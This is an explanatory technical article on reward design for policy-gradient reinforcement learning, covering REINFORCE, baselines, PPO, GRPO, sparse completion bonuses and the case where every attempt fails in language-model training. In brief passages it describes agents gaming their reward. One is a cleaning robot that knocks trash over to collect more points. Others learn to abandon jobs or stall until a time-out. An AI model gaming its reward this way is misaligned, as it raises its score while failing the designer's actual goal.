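# Reward design in policy-gradient reinforcement learning: completion bonuses, penalties, inverse-time rewards and discounting

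## How does a policy-gradient agent turn rewards into behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error rather than being shown the right action. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to control robots, play games and schedule work, and since 2022 it has become a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

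Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that treat behaviour as a set of adjustable probabilities. They shift those probabilities a little at a time in the direction that recent attempts suggest will raise the total reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names two of these methods, PPO and GRPO, as dominant in language-model training.

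Writing the rule that produces the rewards is harder than it looks, even when the goal is as simple as "finish the work quickly". A designer can give a fixed bonus for finishing, shrink the bonus with delay, give the inverse of the time taken, or penalise time, either at the end or as it passes. All of these are meant to make the agent finish quickly, but in experiments some have produced the best possible behaviour and others behaviour worse than choosing at random. The learning rule explains most of these differences, and it is short enough to work through by hand.

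### A clerk who assigns jobs

A clerk assigns incoming jobs to workers. Jobs arrive at random, each worker is faster at some tasks than at others, and the clerk should keep waiting times short. *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Efficient Resource Allocation* (Middelhuis, Bukhsh and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in simulation, with a program as the clerk, and most of the details here follow its set-up.

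The state describes which workers are free, what the others are doing and how many jobs are waiting at each stage when the agent makes a decision. An action either assigns a free worker to a waiting job or postpones the assignment. Postponing can be wise when only a slow worker is free and a fast one may soon become available. An episode is one complete run. In the simulations of Middelhuis and colleagues, it covers 2,500 jobs and ends when the last one is done.

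The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It gives every action a in every state s a probability, written π(a|s), which depends on adjustable numbers called the parameters θ. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) analyses the simplest version, the softmax policy, in which each action in each state has its own parameter and a probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Larger systems use a neural network to compute the probabilities. Both kinds of policy keep the choice partly random, which is necessary because the agent learns about an action only by taking it.

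Finally, the return is the sum of the rewards that follow a decision:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Below 1, it counts for less with each step of delay, which alone gives the agent some incentive to act quickly. The agent's task is to find parameters that maximise the expected return.

### One update by hand

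The oldest policy-gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. After the agent has taken action a in state s and collected the return G, it changes its parameters by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is a small positive number, the learning rate. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) makes the action just taken more probable. A large positive return produces a big step in that direction, a return of zero produces no step, and a negative return moves the parameters the opposite way. Williams adds up the gradients of all the decisions in an episode and multiplies the sum by the one final reward. A good decision and a bad one in the same successful episode therefore both become more likely, and it takes many episodes for the good decisions to become more likely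 than the bad ones.

Suppose the clerk has a single choice, to assign now or postpone. One parameter θ sets the probability of assigning, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p if the clerk assigns and −p if the clerk postpones. In this example, θ starts at 0, so p = 0.5, and α = 0.1. Assigning at once gives a return of 1, and postponing gives a return of 0.2.

If the clerk assigns, the update is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05, and the probability of assigning rises from 0.5 to about 0.512. If the clerk postpones, the update is 0.1 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.01, and the probability of assigning falls to about 0.498. An agent that tries the worse action therefore becomes slightly more likely to repeat it, because its return was above zero. The average update is still correct, because each case occurs half the time and (0.05 − 0.01)/2 = +0.02.

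The average update of 0.02 equals the learning rate times the slope of the expected return. The expected return is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.2. Williams proved the general result that, with one learning rate for all parameters, the average REINFORCE update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward. A single update can move the parameters in the wrong direction, so the algorithm relies on making many updates.

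### Baselines, advantages and critics

The trouble with the postponing clerk is that zero is an arbitrary dividing line between good returns and bad ones. REINFORCE therefore allows a baseline b, a reference value that the agent subtracts from the return before the update:

Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a|s)

With b = 0.6, the average of the two returns, assigning gives an update of 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02, and postponing gives 0.1 × (−0.4) × (−0.5) = +0.02. Both updates now make assigning more likely, and their average is still +0.02.

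Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a baseline b does not change the average gradient. The baseline contributes b times the average of ∇ log π(a|s) over the actions that the policy might take. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, weighting each term by its probability π leaves the sum of the ∇π. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This requires that b not depend on the action the agent took, because otherwise b cannot come outside the sum.

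A baseline does change the variance, which measures how widely single updates scatter around their average. Without one, the clerk's updates were +0.05 and −0.01; with b = 0.6 they are equal. The average return is the usual choice, and Weaver and Tao showed that in a long-running task the best constant baseline approaches the long-term average reward as γ approaches 1. But the average return does not always minimise variance. For a single decision between two actions, Peter Dayan's formula for the best baseline weights each action's return by the probability of the other action. If the clerk already assigns nine times out of ten, the average return is 0.92, but the baseline that minimises variance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The theorem about averages does not cover individual updates. Adding a constant to every reward can flip their sign and cause trouble in practice, as Grosse and Ba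 illustrate in *Lecture 20*.

A baseline may differ from state to state, and the natural choice is then the return that the current policy can expect from that state, its value V(s). Write Q(s, a) for the expected return when the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For the clerk at p = 0.5, assigning has an advantage of +0.4 and postponing has an advantage of −0.4. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the advantages in any state average to zero, so they can't all be positive, however large the rewards are. If all actions lead to the same expected return, every advantage is zero. Advantages also change with the policy. Once the clerk assigns nine times out of ten, V has risen to 0.92, so assigning is only 0.08 better than average and postponing is 0.72 worse.

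In real tasks V(s) is unknown, so a second function, the critic, is trained alongside the policy to estimate it from past returns. The agent can then judge an action before the episode ends by computing r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward r it just received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state s′, minus the estimate for the state it left. A positive result means that things went better than expected. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. It makes updates much less noisy, but the critic's errors pass into the policy, and the critic has little to learn from if the agent has received almost no rewards.

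### What PPO and GRPO add

REINFORCE uses each batch of experience for one update and then discards it. Reusing the batch for several updates would waste less data, but it can carry the policy far from the one that produced the data, often with very bad results. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes this reuse safer. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing this ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the clerk assigned with probability 0.5 when the batch was collected, and assigning turned out well, the incentive to raise that probability stops at 0.6 until fresh data come in. The paper compared versions with and without this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the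 best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version without any restraint averaged −0.39, mainly because it did extremely badly on one task. PPO normally uses a critic to estimate advantages.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a language model on mathematics and gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is usually another model about the same size as the policy, so it takes extra memory and computation, and it is hard to train when only the last word of an answer is rewarded. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that work, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one of four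 answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The group average includes each answer's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. With 64 answers, and before the division, this only multiplies the average update by 63/64.

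### What the designer wants and what the agent receives

Neither algorithm has access to the designer's objective, which is the quantity the designer wants to improve. For the clerk, the objective is the mean cycle time, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion. *Learning policies for resource allocation in business processes* (2023) sets the same target. The reward is the number the agent receives during training, and the agent can increase it without improving the objective. Middelhuis and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for picking up trash and can earn more by knocking the trash over first.

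Four forms of reward for quick completion recur in the literature. Let T be the number of steps a job takes.

- A completion bonus is a fixed reward, say +1, on completion.
- A completion penalty is a reward of −T, also given only on completion.
- A step penalty is a fixed charge, say −1, at every step until the episode ends.
- An inverse-time reward is 1/(1+T) on completion, so it lies between 0 and 1.

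For a single job without discounting, the returns are as follows.

| Reward | Finished in 5 steps | Finished in 50 steps | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion bonus | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Completion penalty | −5 | −50 | 0 |
| Step penalty | −5 | −50 | −1 per step for as long as the episode runs |
| Inverse-time reward | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 1/51 ≈ 0.020 | 0 |

The bonus rewards finishing a job, but it is the same whether the job takes 5 steps or 50, so any pressure towards speed has to come from the discount factor. The completion penalty and the step penalty give the same reward for every completed job. They differ only in the last column, where the completion penalty makes abandoning a job the best outcome available. The inverse-time reward puts the three outcomes for one job in the right order, but a clerk with many jobs is maximising the sum of these rewards, which can rank outcomes differently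 from the individual rewards.

### Termination and time-out

No simulation runs forever, so the software eventually cuts off an attempt that is "never finished". What the agent learns from that attempt depends on how the software records the cutoff.

Termination happens when the task itself ends, for example because the last job is done or a walking robot has fallen over. A time-out only stops the recording of an attempt that could have continued. *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used software library for training environments, calls this truncation and warns that older code often confused it with termination. This confusion gives the critic the wrong training target. Suppose each step has a penalty of −1, the recording stops after 200 steps, and the critic estimates that the unfinished job needs another 30 steps. The target for the last recorded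 step should then be −31, which is its own penalty plus the estimated −30 still to come. If the task had really ended there, the target would be −1. Code that treats the time-out as a termination uses −1, so the critic learns that stalling until the cut-off avoids the remaining penalties. With a completion bonus, the same mistake leads the critic to treat a nearly finished job as worthless.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the effect in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid with two goals that gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, and every attempt stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the cut-off as a real ending headed for the closest goal, even when it could not get there in time. An agent that added the estimated value of the last state at each time-out learned to head for the more valuable goal. They also found a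 large benefit with PPO. A simulated one-legged robot trained with this time-out correction, in attempts of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Some deadlines are part of the task. If the clerk's office closes at five and unfinished jobs are lost, closing time counts as termination. The agent then needs to observe the time remaining, because otherwise identical states call for different actions at noon and at one minute to five. Methods without a critic, such as GRPO, have no value estimate to add at a cut-off, so an unfinished attempt keeps whatever reward the designer's rule gives it.

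### Two ways for a reward to fail

Yang and colleagues warn that a badly specified reward can cause unintended behaviour or make optimization difficult. These problems need different fixes.

Sometimes the policy with the highest return is not the one the designer wanted. With a completion penalty, for example, an agent that leaves every job unfinished collects 0, while an agent that works quickly collects less than 0. A better algorithm does not fix this problem, because it will learn the same unwanted policy sooner.

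In the other case, the best policy is the right one, but the updates do not lead to it. If every attempt brings the same return, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. If returns differ mostly by luck, noise hides the useful part of the signal. Learning is also slow when the policy rarely tries the good action. The slope in the clerk's two-way choice contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so learning starts about 25 times more slowly even if the agent knows the exact gradient. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a softmax policy with exact gradients eventually converges on the best policy if its starting states cover the whole problem. Their result for the plain method gives no bound on how long that takes, and they describe vanishing gradients near poor, almost deterministic policies as a serious practical concern.

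Middelhuis and colleagues give an unusually clear example of an algorithm failing despite a sound reward. They penalised the agent at every decision for the time that all unfinished jobs were accumulating, so the policy with the highest return also had the lowest mean cycle time. PPO found the best policy in only one of their six simulated businesses. With the same reward, an algorithm that tries each available action in repeated simulations and trains the policy to copy the most successful one matched the best policy in all six.

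Both faults can make jobs pile up. Comparing the trained agent's return with that of a simple hand-written policy that finishes its jobs, under the same reward, often shows which fault is responsible. If the agent's return is higher, the reward itself favours leaving jobs undone, and the designer has to change what it measures. If the hand-written policy's return is higher, the agent has failed to find a better policy.

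## When does a bonus for finishing leave the agent with nothing to learn from?

A completion bonus gives a higher expected return to a policy that finishes more often, so it correctly expresses the goal of finishing. But an attempt that earns no bonus has a return of 0, which produces no REINFORCE update. An agent that almost never finishes by chance therefore has almost nothing to learn from.

### Twenty right choices in a row

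Suppose a job passes through H stages, and at each stage the clerk sends it to one of two desks. One desk moves the job on. The other loses it, which ends the attempt with a return of 0. A job that gets through every stage earns a bonus of 1. If the clerk picks the right desk with probability p each time, the chance of finishing, and so the expected return, is

J = p^H

Each stage i has its own parameter θᵢ, which sets p in the same way as in the clerk's single choice. Changing θᵢ alters only one of the H factors, and the slope of that factor is p(1 − p). The slope of the whole expected return is therefore

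∂J/∂θᵢ = p^(H−1) · p(1 − p) = p^H · (1 − p)

With one stage and p = 1/2, the slope is 0.25. With 20 stages, the clerk finishes one job in 1,048,576, and the slope is about 0.0000005.

That average comes from about a million attempts that change nothing and one that produces an update of ordinary size. In 10,000 attempts, the clerk has a 1% chance of succeeding even once. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first success raises each θᵢ by 0.05 and each p from 0.5 to about 0.512. Because all 20 choices improve together, the chance of finishing rises by 64%. The expected wait is about 1,050,000 attempts for the first success, 640,000 more for the second and 400,000 for the third. Most of the training time passes before the third success, and the clerk's behaviour changes only twice in that period.

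A larger bonus makes the update after a success bigger, but it does not bring the first success any sooner. A baseline or critic doesn't help either, since it can only learn that every state seen so far is worth 0. A better starting policy does help. At p = 0.9, the clerk finishes 12% of jobs on the same 20-stage chain and learns without trouble. The expected number of successes in a batch, which is the batch size times p^H, is worth estimating before training. Chains in which a mistake only delays the agent are easier than this one, because the agent can recover.

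Researchers use a similar problem, called deep sea, as a standard test. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and has to reach a reward in the bottom right. According to *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of such tests, random exploration takes an expected 2^N episodes. In experiments in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), an ordinary actor-critic, meaning a policy trained together with a critic, could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes. For an algorithm designed to seek out what it was uncertain about, the number of episodes needed grew only with the square of the depth. At depth 250, this algorithm reached the reward in 99 of 100 runs of a million episodes each. The reward was equally rare for both algorithms, so the exponential growth in episodes comes from exploring at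 random.

### Flat gradients without any noise

One might hope that the trouble is only bad luck in sampling, and that an agent with the exact gradient would escape it. Agarwal and colleagues proved otherwise for a chain of H + 2 states with a reward of 1 at the far end. Each state has four actions, one of which leads towards the reward. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The agent always starts at the beginning of the chain.
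- The discount factor is H/(H + 1).
- The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves, rather than the inputs to a softmax.
- Every action has some chance of being taken, but the right one has a probability below 1/4 in every state.

The size of the gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4), while the policy's return is at least about (H + 1)/8 below the best possible. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the return to escape flat regions do not help either. The constants in the proof are loose, and its conditions cover the ordinary gradient only when H is above roughly 560. For H = 600, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹ and the return is at least 75 below the best possible. An optimiser that treats a small gradient as convergence would stop there. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) derives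 a more general bound, in which the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of receiving any positive reward does.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that methods that explore systematically can solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially in its length. They also analysed the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update so that it no longer shrinks in states the policy rarely visits. With exact calculations, this method comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. But those calculations require the true advantage of every action, which an agent that has never seen the reward cannot estimate.

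The chain is hard partly because every attempt starts at the far end from the reward. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, removed that obstacle. They let attempts start in any state with equal probability, began with a policy that chose all actions equally often, and again supplied exact gradients. They still constructed a problem, with at most three actions per state, on which a softmax policy needs at least

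(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates before its average shortfall drops to 0.07. Here η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still matter. Since it sits in an exponent of an exponent, the bound grows extremely fast.

Learning is delayed because, in most states of Li and colleagues' chain, the agent can either stop and collect about 0.5 at once or carry on and eventually collect nearly 1. Until the agent acts well in the later states, stopping has the higher expected return, so each update makes carrying on less likely. By the time the later choices have improved, the probability of carrying on is so low that it takes a very long time to recover. The number of updates needed at one state grows at least as the 1.5th power of the number needed two states nearer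 the goal. Ignoring constants, if one state needs 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six steps further from the goal would need about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

This reward resembles a completion bonus combined with a consolation reward, such as partial credit for closing a job as unresolved. A plain completion bonus gives no reward for stopping early. The theorem requires a learning rate below (1 − γ)²/5, a discount factor γ above 0.96 and a number of states at least proportional to (1 − γ)⁻⁶, which is already 244 million times an unspecified constant at γ = 0.96. It proves that good coverage of the starting states does not guarantee fast learning, but it describes a worst case and does not predict how long an ordinary task will take.

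### Few actions that pay, or pay that comes late

A completion bonus is sparse in two ways. Few courses of action earn it, and it arrives only at the end. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) call the first spatial sparsity and the second temporal sparsity, and separate the two in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

In the model, an agent tries to meet a target in a space of D dimensions. It chooses M velocities, one for each time step, and their sum determines where it ends up. The reward for reaching the target depends only on this endpoint and follows a narrow bell curve centered on the target's position. A small effort penalty discourages high speeds. The agent learns by REINFORCE and explores by adding a fixed amount of random variation to its velocities.

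Far from the target, the slope of the bump is almost flat. Let E₀ be the squared initial distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective width, which includes the spread of the agent's own exploration. When E₀ is large, the time to learn is approximately

t ≈ C · e^(E₀/2) / E₀

where C depends on the learning rate, the size of the reward, the target's width and the number of dimensions. In the exact version of the formula, an agent that starts four widths away needs about 46 times as long as one that starts two widths away to come within a tenth of a width. An agent that starts six widths away needs about 400,000 times as long. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. It does not grow with M, the number of time steps, and simulations with 500 random seeds in one and two dimensions confirmed this.

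Late reward has a milder effect. The agent first learns to reach the target, then learns to take a straight, economical path. The effort penalty alone sets the speed of this second phase, so a weak penalty makes it slow, but the error still shrinks by a constant fraction per unit of time. Similarly, an agent given a large bonus and a small penalty for effort or time may become reliable well before it becomes efficient.

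Adding steps does not make the pursuit model harder, whereas every stage added to the clerk's chain halves the chance of success. In the pursuit model only the sum of the velocities matters, so a later move can offset a poor early one, and many sequences reach the target. In the chain, each stage is a separate requirement, and a single mistake makes the attempt fail. Difficulty rises exponentially with the number of requirements that must be met together, which is D in the pursuit model and H in the chain, so a long task is not necessarily a hard one.

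Vastola and Rajan also found ways around the slowdown. If the agent explores more widely when it is far from the target and more narrowly as it approaches, the learning time grows with the cube of the initial distance rather than exponentially, although it still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A similar effect can arise without a deliberate schedule when the target's position varies between episodes and the agent observes features that predict it. The agent temporarily responds too strongly to those features, which spreads its endpoints more widely, so it hits the target more often.

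The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. The agent commits to all its velocities in advance and cannot correct its course. Each time step has its own parameters, and the policy is linear. The learning rate increases in proportion to M; with a fixed rate, the time to learn would grow in proportion to the number of steps. Most important, Vastola and Rajan take the limit of infinitely many episodes with infinitely small updates, which removes all sampling noise. Their agent can therefore make steady progress along a slope of one in a million, where a real agent would usually receive a gradient estimate that is zero or mostly noise.

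### What sampling noise adds

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate (the size of its average divided by its typical scatter) for a task made of n subproblems, each solved with probability p once the ones it depends on are solved. With a reward only for solving everything, the ratio falls as p^(n/2). For 20 subproblems and p = 1/2, it is about one in a thousand. Averaging over N attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so the agent needs on the order of a million attempts for one useful update. This agrees with the count of successes on the clerk's chain. In one of their simulated tasks, Fu and colleagues needed more than 12 million samples to observe a single success.

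They also analysed a reward equal to the fraction of subproblems solved, credited to the attempt as a whole. The agent still cannot tell which of its actions earned the reward, but the signal-to-noise ratio falls only as 1/√n, under some regularity conditions. Crediting each segment of the attempt with its own progress raises the ratio further, and in the best case the ratio improves as tasks get longer. The calculation supports Vastola and Rajan's distinction even with noise included. Giving no reward for partial success weakens the signal exponentially, compared with a modest loss from giving a single reward for the whole attempt. Partial credit is risky because an agent can collect it without ever finishing. Fu and colleagues avoid this by giving full credit for every intermediate point once the agent reaches the goal, so no unfinished attempt can earn more than a finished one.

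A designer can also keep the all-or-nothing bonus and change the tasks. *h1* (2025) models the same kind of chain and finds that the number of attempts needed per update is inversely proportional to the success rate. Training first on short chains avoids the exponential growth in attempts, because training at each length raises the success rate at the next. In the paper's experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters was trained on chains of school mathematics problems. At the start, the model solved 83% of single problems but only 3.6% of chains of five. If errors had been independent, it would have solved 39% of those chains, so p^H with a fixed p was far too optimistic. Training only on chains of five lowered the success rate to 1.5%, whereas the same amount of computation spent on gradually longer chains raised it to 9.8%.

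Mixing easy jobs with hard ones can make a completion bonus workable where hard jobs alone would produce batches in which every attempt fails. Two theoretical papers on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, support this. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a very small transformer can learn to follow a path through a graph when only its final answer earns a reward. The training examples must include enough short paths, and learning becomes infeasible as their share approaches zero. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that learning from final answers succeeds up to a critical number of steps, beyond which the gradient is nearly zero.

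### Losing a policy that already works

An agent that has found the reward can also lose it. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, observed this in simulated advertising auctions, where the highest bidder wins the chance to show an advertisement and pays its own bid. The agent pays immediately but receives the value of the advertisements it has shown only at the end of the episode. Its single competitor always bids 5, so an agent that always bids less wins nothing, spends nothing and has a return of exactly 0.

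Suppose each win is worth 10 and only bids above 5 win. A bid of 8 then earns a profit of 2, a bid of 6 earns 4, and a bid of 5.1 earns 4.9, but a bid of 4.9 earns nothing. While the agent is winning, it learns to bid lower because lower winning bids earn more. Once its bids are close to 5, an update that is slightly too large can push most of them below 5. If the average bid fell to 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one bid in 30,000 would still win. Most batches would then contain no wins, and REINFORCE without a baseline would not change the agent's policy on those batches. Kumar and colleagues call this zero collapse.

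A plain completion bonus gives the agent no incentive to move closer to failure, because every success earns the same reward. That incentive appears when the designer adds a penalty that shrinks as the agent does less, and the least-penalised successful behaviour is close to failure. A clerk under pressure to save effort could learn to do less and less on each job until the jobs went unfinished.

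Kumar and colleagues ran small experiments, with five auctions per episode, 50 episodes per update and three random seeds per configuration. In the main comparison, bids started around 10, well above the threshold, so the agent could win from the beginning. They counted a run as collapsed if its average reward reached at least 5 out of a possible 25 in some batch but was below 1 over the last 100 updates.

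With a fixed learning rate, no REINFORCE run kept a high reward over 500 updates. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, all three seeds improved briefly and then collapsed. At 10⁻⁶, two collapsed and one stayed at a low reward. At 10⁻⁵, none reached a useful reward. Adding a baseline did not change these outcomes. The actor-critic collapsed early in all three runs at 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁸, it learned substantially in all three before collapsing. At 10⁻⁹, it improved slowly without collapsing, but 500 updates were too few to tell whether it would have stayed stable near the threshold. These rates look tiny partly because the software summed the errors over each batch instead of averaging them.

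Kumar and colleagues then tried two main remedies. One rescaled each update to limit how far the parameters could move. The other replaced the network's output function, which can become completely flat, with a smooth one called softplus. The table counts the runs across three settings of the learning rate or step limit. "High" means an average reward of at least 5 over the last 100 updates. The settings and training lengths differ between rows, so the counts allow only a rough comparison.

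| Treatment | Updates | REINFORCE, 18 runs | Actor-critic, 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate | 500 | 0 high, 10 collapsed | 3 high, 6 collapsed |
| Limited step size | 1,000 | 18 high, 0 collapsed | 6 high, 2 collapsed |
| Smooth output | 500 | 15 high, 0 collapsed | 3 high, 0 collapsed |
| Both remedies | 1,000 | 17 high, 0 collapsed | 4 high, 5 collapsed |

Both remedies worked well for REINFORCE. None of the nine actor-critic runs with the smooth output collapsed, but this was partly because they learned slowly, and five never reached a reward of 1. In a longer comparison of 1,000 updates, every actor-critic run with the smooth output collapsed at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

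Other measures helped only partly. With the smooth output, a baseline made REINFORCE much steadier at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but did not prevent failure at 10⁻⁴. Starting with high bids let the agent reach the reward at first but did not protect it from failing later. This was still useful, because with a standard initialisation that took no account of the threshold, 23 of 27 runs earned exactly zero throughout training.

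The actor-critic's remaining failures seem to come from its critic. Kumar and colleagues examined one run shortly before it collapsed, in a state with two auctions left. The agent had already won an advertisement slot that would pay 10 at the end, so bidding below 5 was worth about 10, and bidding just above 5 was worth about 15. But the critic estimated the future value at almost zero. Because its estimate left out the final payment, it rated a winning bid as a loss of 5 and a losing bid as no loss, so the policy was updated towards lower bids. Limiting the size of the updates cannot correct their direction. This diagnosis rests on one state in one run, and Kumar and colleagues did not test PPO, whose clipping limits changes in the action probabilities rather than in the parameters.

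## What happens in language-model training when every attempt fails?

In most training on mathematics or code, a language model receives its reward from a single check at the end. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward comes only after the last token, so it is a completion bonus for an episode that can run to thousands of actions. Unless the designer discounts the reward, a long correct answer gets as much as a short one.

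GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, so every advantage is 0 when all eight attempts at a problem fail or all eight pass. The model therefore learns nothing from a uniform group, in which every attempt gets the same reward. Some versions of GRPO add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this penalty still acts on uniform groups, so a model that keeps failing hard problems can drift or even unlearn.

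### The share of usable groups

Let p be the probability that one attempt passes, and let a group contain G independent attempts. All of them pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Every other group is mixed, so the share of usable groups is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one attempt passes | Usable groups, G = 8 | Usable groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
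| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47.4% |

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of usable groups, those with both successes and failures, peaks at p = 1/2 and is close to G × p when p is small. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts in a group. Larger groups are more often usable, but sampling them takes proportionally more compute. At p = 0.01, one group of 64 attempts is no more likely to contain a success than eight groups of 8 combined.

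When a success comes, GRPO gives it a lot of weight. If one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each of the seven failures. As with the clerk's chain, most of the training time goes into waiting for a success.

An average success rate can hide the problem. If a model always passes half of its training problems and always fails the other half, its average is 50%, but none of its groups are usable.

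### How often models fail every attempt

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with four attempts per group. Over all of training, 83% of individual answers scored 0, which they call reward collapse, and 74% of groups had zero advantage because all four answers scored the same. If every problem had the same 17% chance of success throughout, only about 47% of groups would have had zero advantage, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain problems or stages of training. The model spent about 600 updates at almost zero reward before it began to improve.

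Larger models have the same difficulty on harder problems. Liu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed 52% of NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of about 900,000 competition problems. Well into training, about 60% of the problems in a batch were still too hard for the model. Some of these failures may have been answers cut off by the 2,048-token limit. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) warn in *POPE* that a tight length limit makes problems look harder than they are. But the 4-billion-parameter model they tested solved fewer than half of the problems in another widely used training set, even with a 16,000-token limit and 32 attempts per problem.

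Whether a problem is out of reach depends on the model. Liao and colleagues measured the share of problems for which GRPO training never produced a correct answer. On the same training set, this share was 40.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning.

Uniform groups explain only part of the slow progress on hard problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 problems, which earlier work had labelled unlearnable, through five training runs with groups of eight. Groups for these problems were uniform 68.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for learnable problems and 21.3% for easy ones. But all 156 produced at least one usable group, and 35 produced usable groups at least as often as the average learnable problem. The model still improved slowly on those 35.

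### A path-finding task with no successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task on which the starting model never succeeded. The model receives a list of the links in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of length ten leaving a central node, and must write out the path from the centre to a named end point. Following a random branch to its end would give the right answer one time in ten, so the model could not reliably do even that.

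The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with five attempts per problem. Prakash and Buvanesh tried ordinary training and three methods designed to get more out of rare successes:

- Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO splits an answer into steps. It has the model finish the answer several times from before and after each step, and credits the step with the change in the success rate.
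- Progress Rewards adds similar credit for each step to the final reward, but a different model, called the prover, finishes the answers.
- Best-of-N fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right, which should encourage variety.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. Updates with VinePPO and Progress Rewards were about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh ran these two for about five times as long, but their success rate stayed at zero. All four methods learned a small version of the task with three branches of length three, where the model started with about 20% success, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures.

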